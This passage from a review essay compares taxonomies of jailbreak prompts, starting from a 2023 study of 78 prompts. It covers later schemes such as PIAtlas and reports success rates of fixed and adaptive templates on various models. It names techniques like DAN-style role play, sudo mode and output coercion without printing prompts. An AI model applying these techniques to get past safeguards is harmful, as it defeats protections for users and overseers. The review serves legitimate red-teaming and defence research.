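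The authors do not say which model snapshots they tested, and they wrote new questions, so it is hard to say why the rates were so much lower. Their arithmetic is also doubtful, because their design implies 4,250 attempts per model and scenario, but their percentages only work with 1,700. If 4,250 is right, the rate for GPT-3.5 was about 8%.

Safety training made a large difference among open models. In a pilot test for the preprint, Liu and colleagues found that Meta's original LLaMA models had nothing to block prohibited questions. Meta later trained Llama-2-7B-Chat extensively to refuse. When Yu and colleagues tested the 77 templates, an average of 0.96 worked per question on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 57.07 on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model of the same size.

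### Fixed templates on models of 2026

Two evaluations from 2026 tested fixed templates, which do not adapt to the model's replies, though neither used the 78 prompts as a set. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed ways of disguising a request, including a role play in the style of DAN, on two of Anthropic's Claude models. In 46,956 attempts per model, the disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful, a much stricter test than the one used in 2023.

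Attacks that adapted to the model's refusals worked far more often. The strongest succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

Fixed templates still worked on some companies' models, though. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested combinations of publicly known techniques on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas. Of 500 combinations assembled by experts, 385 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5, 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

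Timm et al. mostly rewrote the published techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. If they are right, the original 78 prompts would probably work less often on these models than new prompts based on the same techniques.

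## What later classifications kept and changed

The study had been cited 171 times by 2024. Some later surveys repeated its three types, and other papers split them up and used the parts in larger classifications. A few reused only the prompts, as data. GPTFUZZER, for example, uses 77 of the 78 templates as starting material for a program that writes new variants. Liu and colleagues had suggested much the same approach in the preprint, proposing to split prompts into components and alter each one automatically.

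### Repeating the three types

Later papers sometimes changed the types they repeated. A 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues reinterprets attention shifting as a conflict between training objectives. A model trained both to continue a text and to refuse certain content cannot do both when the text leads to that content. This explanation is more useful than the original remark that the model "may be unaware" of what it reveals, because researchers can study training. But the same conflict arises when a user tells the model to stay in character, so the explanation doesn't distinguish attention shifting from pretending.

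*SoK: Prompt Hacking*, a 2024 review, reverses the original definition of attention shifting by saying that it leaves the goal unchanged. This removes the only distinction the definitions made between attention shifting and pretending.

### From three types to seven families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) merged several earlier classifications into seven families and noted which older categories each corresponds to. The families are impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding, goal conflict and data poisoning (here, feeding the model false premises or bad examples during the conversation).

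They match pretending with impersonation and keep privilege escalation nearly unchanged. Impersonation includes role play and the research pretext but not assumed responsibility, which was pretending's second-largest pattern and applied to 62 of the 78 prompts. Assumed responsibility moves to goal conflict, where it means urging the model to use its own judgement instead of its rules.

The cross-references for attention shifting are less reliable. Giarrusso and colleagues match it with cognitive overload, in which the user buries the request in distracting tasks, puzzles or very long text. They credit cognitive overload to a 2024 study by Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues (not the Yu of GPTFUZZER), which has no category of that name. Giarrusso and colleagues place text continuation, the original example of attention shifting, mainly under goal conflict. They also credit Liu and colleagues with a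 category for character-level encoding, which is not one of the ten patterns.

To test the scheme, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack a small Italian-English model. Impersonation appeared in 51% of the resulting 1,364 conversations, goal conflict in 46%, persuasion in 18%, encoding in 10% and privilege escalation in 7%. On Jailbreak Chat, pretending had appeared in 97% of prompts. The two sets of material were very different, because the students improvised over several messages on assigned tasks, while visitors to the website shared finished templates.

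Privilege escalation also did worse in Rome. It succeeded in 11 of 100 conversations, the second-lowest rate of the seven families, although two of its patterns had topped the preprint's ranking. With so few successes, this ranking is about as fragile as the earlier one.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether a classification helps to detect jailbreaks, which Liu et al. had not done. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 60 without the taxonomy and 71 with it. But the test included no harmless conversations, so the list of attack techniques may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak attempt. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the technique families that the human annotators had marked.

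### Where the ten patterns land in PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis call their 2026 scheme PIAtlas. They assume that the attacker's request is fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker can change to make the model comply. They find six things, and each gives a class:

- **Instruction manipulation** changes the command itself, for instance by cancelling earlier instructions.
- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source, as when a user formats text to look like a system message.
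- **Obfuscation** makes the text harder for a filter to read.
- **Social engineering** supplies a reason to comply.
- **Scenario framing** changes the role or world in which the model answers.
- **Output coercion** dictates the form of the response, such as its opening words.

They then placed the categories of 44 earlier schemes in these classes, including the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Type in the study | Class in PIAtlas |
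|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | Scenario framing |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | Social engineering |
| Research experiment | Pretending | Social engineering or scenario framing |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | Output coercion, sometimes with scenario framing |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | Social engineering |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | Obfuscation |
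| Translation | Attention shifting | Instruction manipulation, sometimes with obfuscation |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing or social engineering |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing |

PIAtlas splits attention shifting across four classes because it sorts by the part of the text that the attacker changed, and the attention-shifting patterns have little in common as text. A user who asks for a passage to be continued controls how the response begins, while one who writes the request as code changes its form. In all of the patterns, the user asks for some other task in place of an answer, but PIAtlas does not sort by task.

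Pretending and privilege escalation largely merge. In borderline cases, Damianakis and Psounis classify a persona given to the model as scenario framing and a role claimed by the user as social engineering. Under this rule, DAN is a persona. The rule also explains why "superior model" has two entries, since that label covers both kinds of claim.

In their mapping, Damianakis and Psounis inconsistently place pretending as a whole under scenario framing but assumed responsibility, which is part of pretending, under social engineering. They also mapped definitions rather than prompts. They call the definition of superior model vague and offer only the closest match for it.

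None of Liu et al.'s patterns falls under structural spoofing. This may be because they collected ChatGPT prompts, and imitating a trusted source is most useful against applications that read emails or web pages. Other gaps come from their list of labels, which had no pattern for demanding that a response open in a particular way or for forbidding refusals. Their coders could not have recorded either one, however often it appeared. Damianakis and Psounis find demands for a particular opening in well-known persona and developer-mode prompts that other researchers tested in 2023.

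PIAtlas's top level wouldn't separate the 78 prompts much, because at least 70 use role play and would fall under scenario framing. Its lower levels would separate them better, since they distinguish an unrestricted AI from a villain, a split personality or a person with a particular job. PIAtlas also has its own nearly universal category, instruction manipulation, which appears in 99.2% of the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled.

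### Sorting by cause, by design and by main mechanism

Wei and colleagues (2023) classified jailbreaks by why safety training fails, and named two causes. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the request comes in a form, such as an encoding, that the model can read but its safety training did not cover.

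Classifying jailbreaks by cause gives developers some idea of what to fix. For example, adding encoded requests to the safety training should help with mismatched generalisation, but would do little about a persona written in plain English. But a coder can't see a cause in the text of a prompt and has to infer it. Most of the 78 prompts would probably count as competing objectives, so we would learn as little about each one from that label as we do from "pretending".

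Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, stayed closer to the original method and grouped prompts by shared design. They sorted ten patterns into four categories (disguised intent, role play, structured response and virtual AI simulation) and added a fifth for hybrids. Translation, text continuation and program execution stay together, but their category is now called "structured response", which is an improvement because it describes the prompts without any theory about the model's attention. The hybrid category is less helpful because it doesn't record which techniques a prompt combines. Allowing several labels per prompt would keep that information.

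In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assign each attack to only one of 17 "leaves", based on its dominant mechanism. The leaves are grouped into eight categories and four families. They needed to state which mechanisms a benchmark covers, which is difficult with overlapping labels. When they tested 11 attacks on eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective.

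Giving each prompt a single label would have prevented one of the problems in the 2023 results, where one weak prompt apparently lowered the success rates of three patterns. But someone has to decide which mechanism is dominant, and the results leave out what the others contributed. The taxonomy also still has one category for combinations, "DAN-style composites", which it places beside simple orders to ignore the rules instead of beside persona role play. Readers can't check how the single-label rule worked for particular attacks, because Maple and colleagues withhold the attack set to prevent misuse and stop developers from training against it.

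Allowing several labels per prompt is better for studying prompts that people actually wrote. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 62% of their benchmark templates combine at least two classes, and Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of their conversations more than one label. Benchmark designers who choose the attacks themselves have more reason to prefer a single label, provided they choose attacks with one clear mechanism.

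### How far anyone has supplied a top-down scheme

Liu and colleagues wanted a taxonomy, derived from principles, that would capture "most, if not all" jailbreak prompts and perhaps reveal new methods. One of their suggestions was to treat the prompts as malware. Brodt and colleagues' promptware kill chain comes close to this, but it puts every jailbreak in the same stage of an attack, so it cannot sort Liu et al.'s 78 prompts.

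Another suggestion was to align jailbreaks with the categories used in software security. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now partly does this. It treats jailbreaking as one technique among many and lists strategies such as role play, fiction and instruction override under it. This gives security teams a shared name for the problem, but the list of strategies is still compiled from known attacks.

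PIAtlas is the most serious attempt at a top-down classification. Its six classes are derived from an explicit but simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis also set conditions for changing the classes. For example, a new class must involve a mechanism that no existing class covers and must appear in at least three independent sources. They call the six classes a heuristic approximation, and the scheme is only partly top-down because they consulted documented attacks while deriving it.

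Their main evidence that the scheme is complete is that none of the 1,488 categories in the 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they set aside 709 of those categories as concerning something else, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text reached the model. The instruction manipulation class also covers any attack that fits nowhere else, since every attack contains an instruction, so the scheme would rarely need another class.

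A better test is whether the scheme helps people notice what they have missed, and PIAtlas does this fairly well. Damianakis and Psounis found that four benchmarks commonly used to test defences for AI agents each cover only two to four of the six classes. None of the four has a template for scenario framing, the class to which most of the 2023 prompts would belong. This finding reveals a gap in testing, but not a new method of jailbreaking, which Liu et al. had also hoped for.

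PIAtlas also includes agreement figures, which the 2023 study lacks. An AI model labelled the records, and the first author independently labelled 300 of them. The two gave identical sets of classes to 87.3% of these records but identical sets of techniques to only 56%. The ten patterns of 2023 are closer to techniques than to classes, so the 2023 study's three coders may well have disagreed often before they settled on an answer. The PIAtlas figures don't measure how well two people unconnected with the scheme would agree.

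### How typical the 78 prompts were

Shen and colleagues eventually gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The 79 from Jailbreak Chat are less than 6% of that total, and they could not reflect what users wrote after May 2023 in response to new models.

A small sample can still be typical if people copy from each other, and many did. Shen and colleagues sorted similar prompts into 131 groups, so counting how many include a prompt from Jailbreak Chat would be a direct check. Comparing the published categories is less informative, because Shen and colleagues did not use the ten patterns. They name privilege escalation as one of the major strategies, and Liu et al. found it in 18% of prompts, but the two teams may not have meant quite the same thing by it.

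Role play was probably common almost everywhere, since impersonation was also the largest family among the students in Rome. But the rarer patterns appear in very few prompts, with one for translation and two for each of five others, so a sample from a different website could easily have changed their order or added patterns that Jailbreak Chat lacked. The same caution applies to GPTFUZZER and other work that starts from these templates, because long personas are overrepresented in them.

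### Was it the first taxonomy?

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues write that there was "no existing taxonomy of jailbreak methodologies", so they evidently did not count the Learn Prompting tutorial they had started from.

In February 2023, three months before Liu et al.'s preprint, Kang and colleagues had adapted three attacks on ordinary programs to language models: obfuscation, splitting a request into pieces, and setting up a fictional situation. Their list was short, and they did not use it to sort a collection of users' prompts. But it did divide jailbreaks by how they work, and it already drew on software security, as Liu et al. would later recommend.

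Rao and colleagues posted a fuller classification in May 2023, the same month as Liu et al. They sorted techniques by the level of language they work at, from spelling up to pragmatics (how context affects meaning), and classified the attacker's intent separately. Their scheme can classify encodings, which the ten patterns leave out. But it would put nearly all of the 78 prompts at the pragmatic level, where role play belongs.

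The claim to be first is therefore too broad, but Liu et al. do seem to have been the first to sort a whole collection of users' jailbreak prompts, count the patterns, and test every prompt against the same questions.
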